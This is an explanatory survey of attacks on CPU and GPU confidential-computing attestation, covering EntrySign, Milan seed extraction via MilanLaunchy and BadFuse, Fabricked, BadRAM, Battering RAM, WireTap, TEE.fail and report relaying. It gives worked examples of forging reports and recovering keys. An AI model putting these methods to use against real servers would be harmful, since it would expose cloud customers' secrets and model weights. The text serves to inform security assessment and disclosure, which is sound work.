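Google reported the flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a confidential fix on 17 December. On 21 January 2025, Google's Tavis Ormandy noticed that the motherboard maker Asus had mentioned the fix on a public download page (TechTarget, *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*). Google and AMD disclosed the flaw on 3 February, 131 days after Google's report. Google called the delay a one-off exception to its disclosure policy and withheld the technical details until 5 March.

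The first announcement covered Zen 1 to Zen 4. AMD added Zen 5 on 7 April, and by August the Google researchers could present arbitrary microcode on Zen 5 (spq (2025), in *EntrySign*). According to AMD's summary in *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), an advisory from the server maker MiTAC, AMD had received no reports of real attacks. This is weak reassurance, because a forged patch disappears at the next restart and may leave no trace.

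Google released zentool, a set of programs for examining, writing, signing and loading microcode patches, along with the details of the flaw. Zentool makes it easier to attack machines that still lack the fix. It also lets outsiders study a layer of the processor that AMD keeps hidden, even from auditors. Their understanding is still incomplete. TechRadar's *Security flaw means AMD Zen CPUs can be "jailbroken"* quotes Google's warning that the tool does not always translate microcode correctly.

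Kollenda's group built on zentool with its own programs for writing patches and testing them on a machine without a full operating system. The group also read the factory microcode of a Zen 1 chip with an electron microscope and could follow some of its algorithms, including the one that decrypts updates. The researchers used machines without the fix for these experiments. A 2025 programming competition challenged entrants to use the flaw to load custom microcode that would let Zen chips run programs written for RISC-V, a different processor design.

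Other researchers are trying to read AMD's official updates so that outsiders can verify the microcode. Area41's *Toward Verifiable Microcode* (2026), a conference talk summary, describes a method for separating a Zen 5 update into its parts and making first guesses at what its instructions do. Decrypting the updates and properly classifying the instructions remain future work.

### A correction installed at every start

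AMD's fix is a microcode update that changes how the processor checks later updates. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode* had already demonstrated this on AMD's older chips, with an update that added its own check. That update had so little space that it had to use a very small cipher and could not include public-key signatures. AMD's fix replaces CMAC with what Google calls a custom secure hash function. If "custom" means that AMD designed the function itself, it has probably had much less outside scrutiny than SHA-256.

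The new check is part of a microcode update, so the old check returns each time the processor restarts. An attacker who loads a forged patch before the update could then prevent the fix from taking effect. AMD therefore also changed the firmware of its Secure Processor (ASP) so that the corrected check is in place before the main cores can try to load a forged patch.

EntrySign is unpatchable in that no update can alter the read-only routine, so every affected chip has the faulty check again whenever it receives power. However, new firmware can disable the routine during each start, so that the published attack fails for as long as the machine runs. This repair is more complete than Intel's for CVE-2019-0090, which could only block the known routes to the flaw. It is no more permanent, though, because rolling back the firmware in the flash chip restores the faulty check. The repair also depends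 on the ASP being secure. On Naples, the first EPYC generation, *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) had already shown that an attacker could run custom code on the ASP through old firmware that the boot ROM still accepts.

### Why an operating-system update is not enough

Operating systems normally deliver microcode updates, but an operating system starts only after the ASP has finished the early boot, too late to guarantee that the corrected check came first. The ASP's firmware comes with the board's main firmware (often called the BIOS). AMD supplies a package to the board makers, each maker builds it into the firmware for its own models and tests it, and the owner installs the result.

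Board makers take time to release fixes. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) lists 38 entries for boards and board families, each with its own fixed version, and describes testing as still under way. MiTAC published its list of fixed versions on 3 June 2025, almost six months after AMD gave customers the first packages. Software vendors can do little to speed this up. Red Hat states in *CVE-2024-36347* that it has almost no insight into microcode files and in most cases only passes them on.

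In February 2025, *x86/microcode/AMD* (Petkov, 2025) added a stopgap to the Linux kernel. On machines without the fix, the kernel loads only microcode whose SHA-256 hash is on a built-in list. In April, Petkov extended the check to Zen 5, partly because people were extracting microcode from firmware packages and sharing it. The check protects owners from loading a forged file by accident, but a hostile administrator can turn it off with a boot option or run a different kernel.

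Machines with old firmware also cannot load newer microcode, because it uses a signature format that the old routine cannot verify. Trying to load it causes a processor fault. Since October 2025, AMD's update files have therefore contained two patches for each type of processor, and Petkov changed the kernel to choose between them based on the revision already running. On Milan, for example, revisions up to 0x0A0011DA belong to the old format, and the first fixed revision is 0x0A0011DB.

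However, Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) describes the microcode patch of 27 October 2025 as the last version compatible with old firmware. A machine whose board maker never issues new firmware therefore stays vulnerable to EntrySign and also misses microcode fixes for any processor flaw discovered later. An older kernel can make this worse, because trying to load newer microcode may leave the machine with the version in its outdated firmware. As of April 2026, Ubuntu had the necessary kernel change in its newest release and was still preparing it for earlier ones.

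### What a remote customer can check

An administrator can compare the machine's microcode revision with AMD's list. A remote customer cannot rely on the reported revision, because forged microcode could report any revision. The attestation report, which contains a security version number (SVN) for the SEV firmware, is better evidence. AMD's bulletin lists the minimum SVNs.

| EPYC generation | Cores | First fixed package | Minimum SEV firmware SVN in the report |
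|---|---|---|---|
| Naples | Zen 1 | 13 December 2024 | No SEV-SNP |
| Rome | Zen 2 | 13 December 2024 | No SEV-SNP |
| Milan | Zen 3 | 13 December 2024 | 24 (hexadecimal 18) |
| Genoa | Zen 4 | 16 December 2024 | 23 (hexadecimal 17) |
| Turin | Zen 5 | Planned for April 2025 | Not given; SEV firmware 1.55.59 |

AMD says that the virtual machine can verify the fix itself, but it is safer for the customer to verify the report on a computer elsewhere. On an unfixed host, the operator's forged microcode could be executing the instructions that the virtual machine uses to check the signature, and could make a failed check appear to succeed.

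If the operator returns the host to old firmware, the host's reports should show a lower SVN, and the customer can refuse to send any secrets. This works as long as the keys behind the reports are safe, which is no longer certain on Milan because Shen and Qin have extracted the root seed.

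## AMD's secure processor: the attestation seed of EPYC Milan

Every fix that a remote customer can check on an AMD server, including the one for EntrySign, depends on a secret 32-byte root seed in the processor's fuses. The chip uses this seed to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. In a May 2026 preprint, Shen and Qin showed how an administrator can extract the seed without opening the server from EPYC Milan, the first generation to support SEV-SNP.

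### The processor that signs the reports

The AMD Secure Processor (ASP) signs the attestation reports of confidential virtual machines. According to Asad and colleagues, it also creates each machine's memory encryption key and loads it directly into the memory controller. It keeps each machine's records, including the digest of its starting contents and its security policy, in an encrypted page of the server's main memory called the guest context page. It also starts, stops and migrates the machines.

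The hypervisor sends requests to the ASP through a mailbox, but no privilege on the main cores lets it read the ASP's internal state. An attacker who can run code on the ASP is already inside this isolation boundary.

### A key for every firmware version

AMD's first two versions of the technology, SEV and SEV-ES, gave each chip one fixed signing key. In 2019, *Insecure Until Proven Updated* showed that an attacker could load old, faulty firmware, read out the key and sign a false report that the chip was running the newest firmware. Updating the firmware did not prevent this, because the new version used the same key.

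SEV-SNP instead gives each security version number (SVN) its own key, using the hash chain described earlier. A toy version of the scheme has four firmware versions, 0 to 3. Its hash function H squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by 253. If the root seed is 100, the chain is:

s₃ = 100, s₂ = H(100) = 133, s₁ = H(133) = 232, s₀ = H(232) = 188.

| Firmware version | Value it receives | Values it can compute | Versions it can sign for |
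|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 133, 232, 188 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 133 | 232, 188 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 232 | 188 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 188 | None | 0 |

Suppose version 1 has a flaw, and AMD fixes it in version 2. The attacker reinstalls version 1, exploits the flaw and obtains 232. From this they can compute 188, so they can sign reports as version 1 or version 0. To sign as version 2, they would need to find 133, a number whose square leaves the remainder 232. They could try every number in this small example, but AMD's values have 256 bits, which makes that impossible. A customer who insists on version 2 is therefore safe, even though the attacker fully controls version 1.

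An attacker who knows the root seed, however, can start from 100, compute all the other values in three steps, and sign for any version. If AMD has released only versions 0 to 2, the attacker can already sign as version 3.

Real chips use three such chains in sequence. The boot ROM follows the first chain down to the loader's SVN. That result, hashed once more, starts the second chain, for the SEV firmware, and the second chain's result starts the third, for microcode. The signing key therefore depends on all three version numbers. An attacker who controls an old loader can compute the keys for every SEV firmware version combined with that loader, so a customer has to set a minimum version for the loader too.

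Cloud providers can instead have the ASP sign reports with their own key. But the machine receives that key over a channel protected by the chip's versioned key, so the provider's key is no more secure than the root seed.

### A signature on the encrypted code

To reach the seed, Shen and Qin first needed to run their own code on the ASP. They did this by exploiting a flaw in how the Milan boot ROM checks the loader, and named the attack MilanLaunchy.

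AMD encrypted Milan's early loaders, so the boot ROM must decrypt them before running them. On Zen 1 chips, AMD's signature covers the decrypted code, so tampering with the decryption key changes that code and makes the signature check fail. Milan's signature covers the encrypted code instead, so it remains valid whatever key the boot ROM uses.

In a simplified example, AMD encrypts the instruction 5 by XORing it with the key 3, then signs the result, 5 ⊕ 3 = 6. With the correct key, the chip recovers 6 ⊕ 3 = 5. If an attacker changes the key to 1, the chip gets 6 ⊕ 1 = 7 and runs a different instruction, but the signature on 6 is still valid.

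The decryption key is in the flash chip, where an attacker can replace it. AMD encrypted it and added a check value, but both protections depend on a secret key in the boot ROM that is the same in every Milan processor. Extracting this secret key may be difficult, but an attacker who has done it on one chip can prepare a replacement decryption key that every Milan processor will accept, without repeating the extraction on the server under attack. The EntrySign vulnerability came from a similar error, since AMD relied there too on a key that all the chips share.

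A wrong decryption key normally turns the loader into random data. The attacker can try keys until the first instruction decrypts to the one they want. This instruction is 32 bits long, so the search takes about 2³² attempts, or a few minutes on average. Choosing the first two instructions would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is impractical.

One instruction is enough if it jumps to code the attacker has already placed in the ASP's memory. The attacker can place code there because the boot ROM copies a loader into memory before checking it. If the check fails, the boot ROM switches to a backup loader but does not erase the rejected one. The attacker can therefore put the code in a loader that will be rejected and supply an old loader with a valid AMD signature as the backup.

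Shen and Qin used this to run their own complete loader, and the server then started its operating system normally. Their test machine had EPYC 7413 processors on a Tyan S8036GM2NE board and ran Ubuntu 22.04. They rewrote the flash chip through the board's baseboard management controller (BMC). Their code on the ASP wrote its results into main memory, where the operating system could read them. The attack requires administrator rights on the host and the ability to change the flash chip's contents. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker who has both.

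### Why the 2021 fix was not enough

AMD had announced the decryption flaw in November 2021 as CVE-2021-26315, without technical details. The public record, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2021-26315* (2021), classifies it only as insufficient verification of data authenticity. Shen and Qin had to work out the cause by analysing the firmware.

They also worked out that, in response, AMD had stopped encrypting the loader and raised its SVN, starting with version 1.0.0.3 of MilanPI, the firmware package it supplies to board makers. These changes did not stop the attack, because Milan's boot ROM still starts old loaders.

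The higher SVN was meant to make the attack useless against SEV-SNP, because an old loader receives only the value for the lowest SVN (188 in the toy example). Shen and Qin agree that this is cryptographically sound, but it protects the customer only as long as code on the ASP cannot discover the root seed.

### Fuses that can still be burned

The boot ROM reads the root seed from the fuses at each start and then blocks further reads until the next power cycle. Shen and Qin confirmed that reads after this lock return only zeros.

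The loader writes to fuses through separate hardware, which it needs so that a server maker can permanently record its own signing key in the processor. Shen and Qin found that the loader can also use this hardware to write to the fuses that hold the seed. Either AMD left out write protection for those fuses, or the protection exists but is off by default. An update that turned it on would not help, because the attacker can start an old loader that leaves it off.

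The researchers call the second half of their attack BadFuse, and describe two ways to obtain the seed.

The first attack lets an attacker sign the chip's firmware in place of AMD. The boot ROM normally checks AMD's public key against a hash stored in its own code. However, the chip also has fuses, undisclosed by AMD, for the hash of another public key. If these fuses are not empty, the boot ROM uses the hash in them instead. An attacker can burn in the hash of their own key, then sign a loader that has the highest possible SVN, 255. The boot ROM treats the loader as the newest possible version and gives it a value from the top of the chain, from which the attacker can compute the keys for every version.

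The second method finds the seed one bit at a time. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The attacker tries to burn one bit of the seed, restarts the server and checks whether the derived signing key has changed. The key changes only if the bit was 0, because burning a bit that is already 1 has no effect. Recovering the whole seed requires 256 restarts, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes each.

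AMD had designed error correction and a checksum for the seed, which would have limited how many bits an attacker could change before the chip refused to start. Both were switched off on the chips Shen and Qin examined.

The second method leaves every bit of the seed set to 1, so the chip can no longer produce its original signatures. The attacker, who has a copy of the original seed, can still sign reports on any computer. The first method also alters the chip permanently. But a remote customer cannot inspect the fuses and relies on the attestation report to learn about the chip.

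### AMD's replies

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD asked them to keep it secret until 24 February, then until 12 May, because it also affected a line of workstation processors. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes it as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is impossible on firmware version MilanPI 1.0.0.3 or later.

That statement is correct for a server that is running newer firmware, but it does not help when the attacker chooses the firmware.

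The researchers reported BadFuse on 8 April. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary". AMD argued that BadFuse requires MilanLaunchy first, and that MilanLaunchy uses a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This argument is unconvincing because the 2021 fix left that flaw open and relied on the seed staying secret, which is the protection BadFuse breaks.

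The work is a preprint, but there is good reason to take it seriously. Shen and Qin say they have published the source code of the complete attack, so other researchers can test it. AMD accepted the report on MilanLaunchy and, in its reply on BadFuse, did not dispute that the attack works. Asad and colleagues also treat the extraction as demonstrated and use it as an example of what happens when the ASP's protections fail.

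AMD may be able to do little for Milan chips already in use. Shen and Qin recommend write-protecting the seed, making error correction mandatory and removing the alternative public key. They also suggest deriving the attestation keys partly from the public key, so that firmware signed by someone else would produce different ones. Most of these changes would require new silicon.

Another proposal is to derive the keys from the firmware's contents instead of its version number, so that altered firmware would always receive the wrong key. AMD could then no longer release several builds under one SVN, and updated firmware would lose the ability, which SEV-SNP deliberately provides, to sign reports for an earlier version.

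### Which processors are affected

The decryption flaw affects Milan processors (the EPYC 7003 series), their embedded versions and the Threadripper PRO 5900 WX workstation processors. The workstation chips have no versioned attestation keys, so their owners cannot use attestation to detect an old loader. AMD advises them to enable whatever protection their machines offer against changes to the flash chip. Shen and Qin warn that someone in the supply chain could use MilanLaunchy to plant code on these processors, or on EPYC servers whose owners do not use SEV-SNP. The machine would start normally, and the attack would bypass the server maker's check of the main firmware. Rewriting the flash chip with an official image removes the planted code.

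On Zen 4 and Zen 5 server chips, the signed part of the loader includes a hash of the decrypted code, so a wrong decryption key is now detected and MilanLaunchy fails. It is unclear whether the seed fuses on these chips are better protected, because Shen and Qin report BadFuse only on Milan. Someone who found another way to run code on a newer ASP could test this.

In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed issues that could allow code execution on the ASP in Milan, Genoa and Turin, the three generations with SEV-SNP. AMD credited Muyan Shen, the preprint's first author, but gave no technical details. It said the attack requires physical access and is outside the threat model, but offered updates as an extra precaution.

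A customer can recognise these updates by a bit in the attestation report. However, AMD notes that the Milan update did not raise the loader's version number. If the fault is in the loader, the faulty and corrected versions receive the same key material, and an attacker who controls the faulty version could sign a report with the bit set.

### Earlier attacks through the supply voltage

Researchers had already extracted seeds from AMD processors, but only with physical access to the machine. Shen and Qin credit the first such attack to Robert Buhren and colleagues, in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021). The team sent false commands over the connection that controls the processor's supply voltage. A brief voltage disturbance at the right moment made the boot ROM accept firmware without a valid signature. The researchers gave this firmware the highest SVN and used it to extract the seeds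 of Zen 1 to Zen 3 chips, which include Milan.

In *faulTPM* (2023), Hans Niklas Jacob and colleagues applied a similar technique to the built-in Trusted Platform Module (TPM) of AMD's consumer processors. Both attacks usually require opening the case.

Since 2021, a company that owns Milan servers and wants to deceive an outside inspector has had a published way to obtain the servers' seeds. For such a company, the 2026 attack is mainly more convenient. It matters more in a cloud, where a dishonest administrator, or someone who has stolen an administrator's credentials, may have no access to the building.

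### Fabricked, a forgery that AMD could fix

In April 2026, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, another software-only attack that produces false attestation reports. It causes the ASP to sign a false report, without extracting any key.

An EPYC processor consists of several pieces of silicon connected by AMD's Infinity Fabric. Routing rules determine whether a request goes to main memory or to a device, such as a network card. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, found that the ASP sets the rules for main memory, while the board's firmware sets those for devices and is then supposed to send the ASP a request to lock the rules. SEV-SNP treats this firmware as untrusted, but the ASP did not check that the rules were locked. When the researchers removed the lock request from the firmware, the hypervisor could change the device rules while the server was running.

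This is harmful because, as the researchers discovered, the Infinity Fabric checks the ASP's requests against the device rules first, even when the requests are for main memory. An attacker can therefore divert what the ASP writes.

The researchers used this against the reverse map table, which records who owns each page of memory and stops the hypervisor from altering a confidential virtual machine's pages. The ASP fills in this table when SEV-SNP starts, but the researchers diverted its writes to an address where they had no effect. The ASP reported success, but the table still contained whatever the hypervisor had put there. The hypervisor could then overwrite protected memory, including the guest context page, which holds the virtual machine's digest and security policy.

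In one experiment, the team switched on debug mode, in which the hypervisor can have the ASP decrypt a virtual machine's memory. The bit that controls this mode is encrypted, so the hypervisor cannot set it directly. But replacing the encrypted block with another value scrambles its contents, which gives the bit a 50% chance of being on. Over 1,006 runs, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The hypervisor does this after attestation, when the customer has already seen a report showing that debugging was off.

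In the other experiment, the team forged the report itself. They started the genuine image and saved its encrypted digest, then started a malicious image and overwrote its digest with the saved one. When the malicious image requested a report, the ASP signed the digest of the genuine image every time.

The researchers tested Fabricked only on a Zen 5 processor because they had no suitable boards for older processors. The board they used accepts modified firmware. Some boards accept only firmware signed by their maker, but this restriction does not protect a customer from a cloud provider that designs its own boards.

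AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-54510, with a severity of 5.9 out of 10. Its description mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but the advisory also includes updates for Milan and Genoa.

| EPYC generation | First fixed package | Release date | Minimum SEV firmware SVN in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | MilanPI 1.0.0.J | 2 December 2025 | 29, with mitigation bit 4 |
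| Genoa | GenoaPI 1.0.0.H | 15 December 2025 | 28 |
| Turin | TurinPI 1.0.0.8 | 26 November 2025 | 5 |

AMD describes the flaw as a missing check in the ASP's firmware, which an update can add. The order in which the Infinity Fabric applies its rules may be a hardware fault, and Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether correcting it would require a new processor. Even without that correction, they expect the attack to fail if the ASP makes sure the rules are locked and then checks them again.

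An attacker who has extracted a Milan seed can keep signing reports after every update. Fabricked gives an attacker nothing lasting. Once the operator installs the update, the ASP stops signing false digests, and if the operator returns to the old firmware, the report shows a lower SVN.

### What a patch is worth to a remote customer

Customers have to check for such updates often. The same ETH Zurich group has published related attacks on the ASP's access to memory. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) tricked the ASP into writing values chosen by the attacker. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made it read outdated data from main memory while newer values were still in the main cores' caches. Other flaws, such as *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues), are in the main cores.

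The Hacker News (2026) reported two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, from ETH Zurich. AMD's first fixes are dated 12 August, but the company planned to send the platform firmware to server makers only in November and December. To check whether a server has the fixes, customers will again have to rely on evidence from the machine.

AMD told customers to check the attestation report for the EntrySign fix, and gives similar advice for Fabricked. On Milan, an attacker with the root seed can forge both the version numbers and the mitigation bits in the report, so customers can't rely on it to tell which patches a server has.

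If an honest operator installs the patches, they still protect the customer against other attackers, such as someone who breaks into the hypervisor but does not have the seed. But the customer has to trust the operator's claim that the patches are installed, as on an ordinary rented server.

In the earlier example of the company that sends the decryption key for its model weights to a rented virtual machine, a dishonest operator needs the seed from only one Milan processor, which could be in another building. Whatever patches the servers have, the operator can then run an altered copy of the company's image without memory protection, forge a report that passes the company's checks, and read the key when it arrives.

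The stolen seed belongs to one chip, and each forged report has to carry that chip's identity. A customer with thousands of virtual machines might therefore notice that one processor seems to be running far too many of them, but a customer with a single machine would not. As with Intel's keys, revocation helps only once the manufacturer learns of the theft.

Customers who trust their cloud provider can reasonably keep using Milan servers and ask the provider to keep installing updates. But a customer who needs protection from the provider should not accept a Milan attestation report as proof, no matter how recent the firmware version it shows.

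## Memory encryption without freshness: attacks on the memory bus

Customers who refuse to rent EPYC Milan servers still depend on another circuit that no update can change, the one that encrypts main memory. In Intel's and AMD's current server TEEs, this encryption protects data if someone steals a memory module. It does not provide freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the value last written there. It is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers exploited these two weaknesses with cheap hardware and forged attestation reports on servers from both makers.

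### Equal data, equal ciphertext

As Chuang, Seto and colleagues found in *TEE.fail*, Intel's TDX encrypts memory with the AES cipher in a mode called XTS. In simplified form, the processor turns a block of data P into the ciphertext

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T.

E is encryption with a secret key, and T is a number that the processor derives from another secret key and the block's address. The same data therefore encrypts differently at different addresses, but T does not change over time.

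A toy version can reuse the EntrySign example's cipher, where E(x) is the remainder when 5x + 3 is divided by 16. Suppose T is 6 for location A and 9 for location B.

| Write | Value | Calculation | Ciphertext in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, to A | 5 | E(5 ⊕ 6) ⊕ 6 = 2 ⊕ 6 | 4 |
| Second, to A | 7 | E(7 ⊕ 6) ⊕ 6 = 8 ⊕ 6 | 14 |
| Third, to A | 5 | E(5 ⊕ 6) ⊕ 6 = 2 ⊕ 6 | 4 |
| Fourth, to B | 5 | E(5 ⊕ 9) ⊕ 9 = 15 ⊕ 9 | 6 |

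An attacker who watches location A sees the ciphertext 4, then 14, then 4 again, and can tell without the key that the first value has returned. If they know from the program's code that the first value was 5, they know the third was 5 too. By collecting pairs of ciphertext and data, they can build a dictionary that translates one into the other.

The lack of freshness allows a different attack. Suppose 5 means that a user has access and 7 means that the user has lost it. After the second write, memory contains 14. If an attacker puts the old 4 back, the processor decrypts it to 5, and the user has access again. The processor accepts the old ciphertext because it is still valid.

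This kind of encryption also does not detect arbitrary changes. If the attacker writes 15 to location A, the processor decrypts it to 8, which is probably meaningless but causes no error.

### The integrity tree in early SGX

A processor can avoid both weaknesses by counting the writes to each location and including the count in the encryption. In the toy example, it could XOR the 6 for location A with the count. The first write, of 5, would then use 6 ⊕ 1 = 7 and give the ciphertext 10. The third write, also of 5, would use 6 ⊕ 3 = 5 and give the ciphertext 6. If an attacker then put back the old ciphertext, 10, the processor would read 9 instead of 5.

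A processor has no room for billions of counters, so it has to keep them in main memory too, where an attacker could restore an old counter together with the old data. Early SGX, on desktop and laptop processors, prevented this with an integrity tree. A check value covers each small group of counters, another covers each group of check values, and so on up to a single root, which stays inside the processor. When the processor reads a block, it checks the values along the path from that block towards the root. If an attacker replaces everything in memory with an older copy, the copy will not match the root.

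The tree takes up more space and slows the processor more as the protected memory grows. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel abandoned the early design to increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Processors move memory in blocks of 64 bytes, so 512 megabytes contain about 8 million blocks and a terabyte about 17 billion. If each value in the tree covers eight values below it, the smaller memory needs eight levels and the larger one twelve. With 8 bytes per counter, the counters alone would take up 128 gigabytes of the terabyte. The processor can keep recently used parts of the tree in its caches, but programs that use a lot of memory still slow down considerably.

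Intel left the integrity tree out of Scalable SGX, the version of SGX for large servers. TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP don't have one either. They rely mainly on access rules inside the processor, which stop the hypervisor from writing to a protected virtual machine's memory. These rules don't stop someone who can tamper with the memory bus outside the processor.

### BadRAM and its fix

Every memory module has a small configuration chip from which the firmware reads the module's size. In December 2024, a team from Belgium, Germany and Britain disclosed BadRAM, an attack that makes this chip report a false size. Wilke (2025), one of the team, included the work in a doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck.

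Suppose a memory module has four locations, at addresses 0 to 3, but reports that it has eight. The processor will then also use addresses 4 to 7. The module ignores the extra binary digit, so address 6 (110 in binary) leads to the same location as address 2 (010). Engineers call address 6 an alias of address 2. If the access rules bar the hypervisor from address 2, it can reach the same location through address 6.

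Through the alias, the hypervisor sees only ciphertext, but it can save this ciphertext and put it back later. On SEV-SNP, BadRAM did this with the encrypted digest of a virtual machine's starting contents, so that an altered machine received a genuine machine's attestation report. Fabricked later forged reports in much the same way, but reached the digest through AMD's routing rules. BadRAM needed about $10 of equipment and brief access to a memory module, and it worked with both DDR4 and DDR5, the two most recent standards for server memory.

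Scalable SGX and TDX were not vulnerable, because they already checked for aliases at start-up. AMD added a similar check in a firmware update, and customers can see in the attestation report whether it has run. This fix works against BadRAM because the configuration chip has to give the false size at start-up, when the firmware runs the check.

Creating memory aliases does not always require physical access. In August 2026, researchers from Birmingham and Durham presented "Download More RAM", which creates aliases on Windows PCs with a script. According to Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026), several vendors sell modules with configuration chips that any sufficiently privileged program can rewrite, contrary to guidance from JEDEC, the industry's standards body. The researchers estimate that the affected product lines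 make up more than half of the market for high-performance consumer memory. They used the aliases to break Windows's hypervisor-based isolation, not a server TEE. Still, an attack that requires physical access on one machine may require only administrator rights on another with cheaper or less carefully made memory.

### Battering RAM and WireTap

A start-up check can't find aliases created later, so some of the BadRAM researchers built an interposer that behaves normally until the check is over. Their attack, Battering RAM, became public in October 2025. Flipping a switch makes the interposer start redirecting protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, the researchers wrote on a website about the attack (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of them work, put the interposer's cost at less than 50 euros. It works only with DDR4 memory.

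Scalable SGX encrypts all the programs it protects with the same key. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that the researchers copied a victim's ciphertext into a protected program of their own, which could then read the decrypted data. SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, so copying the ciphertext does not reveal the data. But the researchers could again save the encrypted digest of a genuine machine, put it back while a malicious one was starting, and obtain a valid report.

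WireTap, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed in the same month, uses an interposer that costs about $1,000. The interposer only observes the traffic on a DDR4 bus and does not change anything in memory. The researchers used the dictionary method to recover the key of the Quoting Enclave, the Intel program that signs SGX attestation reports. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* points out that an attacker with this key can pose as genuine SGX hardware.

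On 22 October, Keysight wrote that neither attack applied directly to DDR5 or to TDX. This was correct, but the WireTap team published an attack on both six days later.

### TEE.fail: keys from fully updated machines

DDR5 is faster than DDR4, so its bus traffic is harder to capture. Earlier work estimated that the equipment for such attacks cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues needed less than $1,000, because they bought outdated instruments second-hand and slowed the memory down until the instruments could record its traffic.

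Their interposer could observe only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 before a DDR5 server can use SGX or TDX. But the attacker controls the operating system, which chooses where a program's data goes in memory. The researchers worked out which addresses belong to which module, placed the target data on the module they were watching, and made the processor send it to memory instead of keeping it in its caches.

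They then attacked Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave, the program at the top of Intel's attestation system. On each server, this enclave holds a secret called the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies the attestation key. The attestation key signs the reports for both SGX and TDX, so anyone who has the PCK can certify an attestation key of their own.

The enclave signs with ECDSA, a common signature scheme that needs a new secret number k for every signature. The main part of the signature is

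s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n,

where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, n is a public constant, and r is a public number derived from k. The notation "mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k. Someone who learns k can solve the equation for the private key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n.

With the small numbers n = 11, h = 5, r = 2 and s = 10, an attacker who learns that k is 3 calculates 10 · 3 − 5 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. The inverse r⁻¹ is 6, because 2 · 6 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1. The attacker then multiplies 3 by 6 to get 18, which leaves a remainder of 7, so the private key is 7. Without k, every possible key would remain a candidate.

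To use k, the signing program divides it into short pieces. It first prepares a table with one entry for each value a piece can have, then fetches the matching entry for each piece. The entries are encrypted, but equal data gives equal ciphertext. The researchers collected the ciphertexts in a dictionary and recognised each entry as the program fetched it, which let them recover k piece by piece after observing only one signature.

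With the PCK, they could sign reports for SGX and TDX machines that did not exist. An attacker can do this on any computer, even one without an Intel processor. The machine that supplied the key had all the updates, and Intel's attestation service classified it as "UpToDate", its best status. Intel therefore could not argue that the owner had failed to install updates, as it could in the Gemini Lake case.

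*TEE.fail* (2025) lists Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 series as affected. The researchers also tested an AMD Zen 5 server that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor. That protection works inside the processor, so they could still read the ciphertext on the bus. They extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running in a confidential virtual machine. The OpenSSL code was written to avoid leaking secrets through its timing, but this does not hide repeated ciphertexts. The key belonged to the software in the virtual machine and was not the key that AMD's Secure Processor uses to sign attestation reports.

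Chuang and colleagues then tried the attack on services that people use. They showed that an operator of BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month in transactions for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, could extract its configuration secrets and secretly trade ahead of its users. On Secret, a network for confidential contracts, all participating machines share one master key. The researchers obtained that key by attacking the SGX program on a single machine, and they did not need the machine's PCK.

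### A borrowed report from a graphics processor

AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so customers need to trust the GPU as well as the main processor (CPU). NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode with its own attestation. A customer using this mode checks two reports. The CPU's report identifies the software in the virtual machine, and the GPU's report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running in confidential mode.

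The customer also needs to know that the GPU in the second report is connected to the virtual machine in the first. But the GPU's report does not identify a virtual machine, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. So the customer has to rely on the virtual machine's software to use the right GPU, and trusts that software because of the CPU's report.

An attacker with a stolen PCK can forge the CPU's report, then request a GPU report from another computer and present it as coming from their own machine. A random number in the customer's request does not prevent this, because the attacker can forward the number to the other computer and return the signed report. Both reports pass the customer's checks, although the workload is running on a machine with no protection.

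Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with two applications that use dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running software under TDX. One hosts programming notebooks, and the other is a front end for a large language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE.

In the earlier example, the company sending the key for its model weights would see valid Intel and NVIDIA reports, but the operator could still read the key, the weights and every user's conversation with the model. NVIDIA's report was genuine, but it described a GPU that was not used for the customer's work. The researchers did not break the GPU or extract any key from it.

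### DDRop: writes that disappear

TEE.fail could read data from a DDR5 bus but could not change it. Redirecting addresses, as Battering RAM does, is impractical on DDR5 because the newer standard sends addresses and commands in a different format. In September 2026, *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, presented an interposer that instead drops selected writes.

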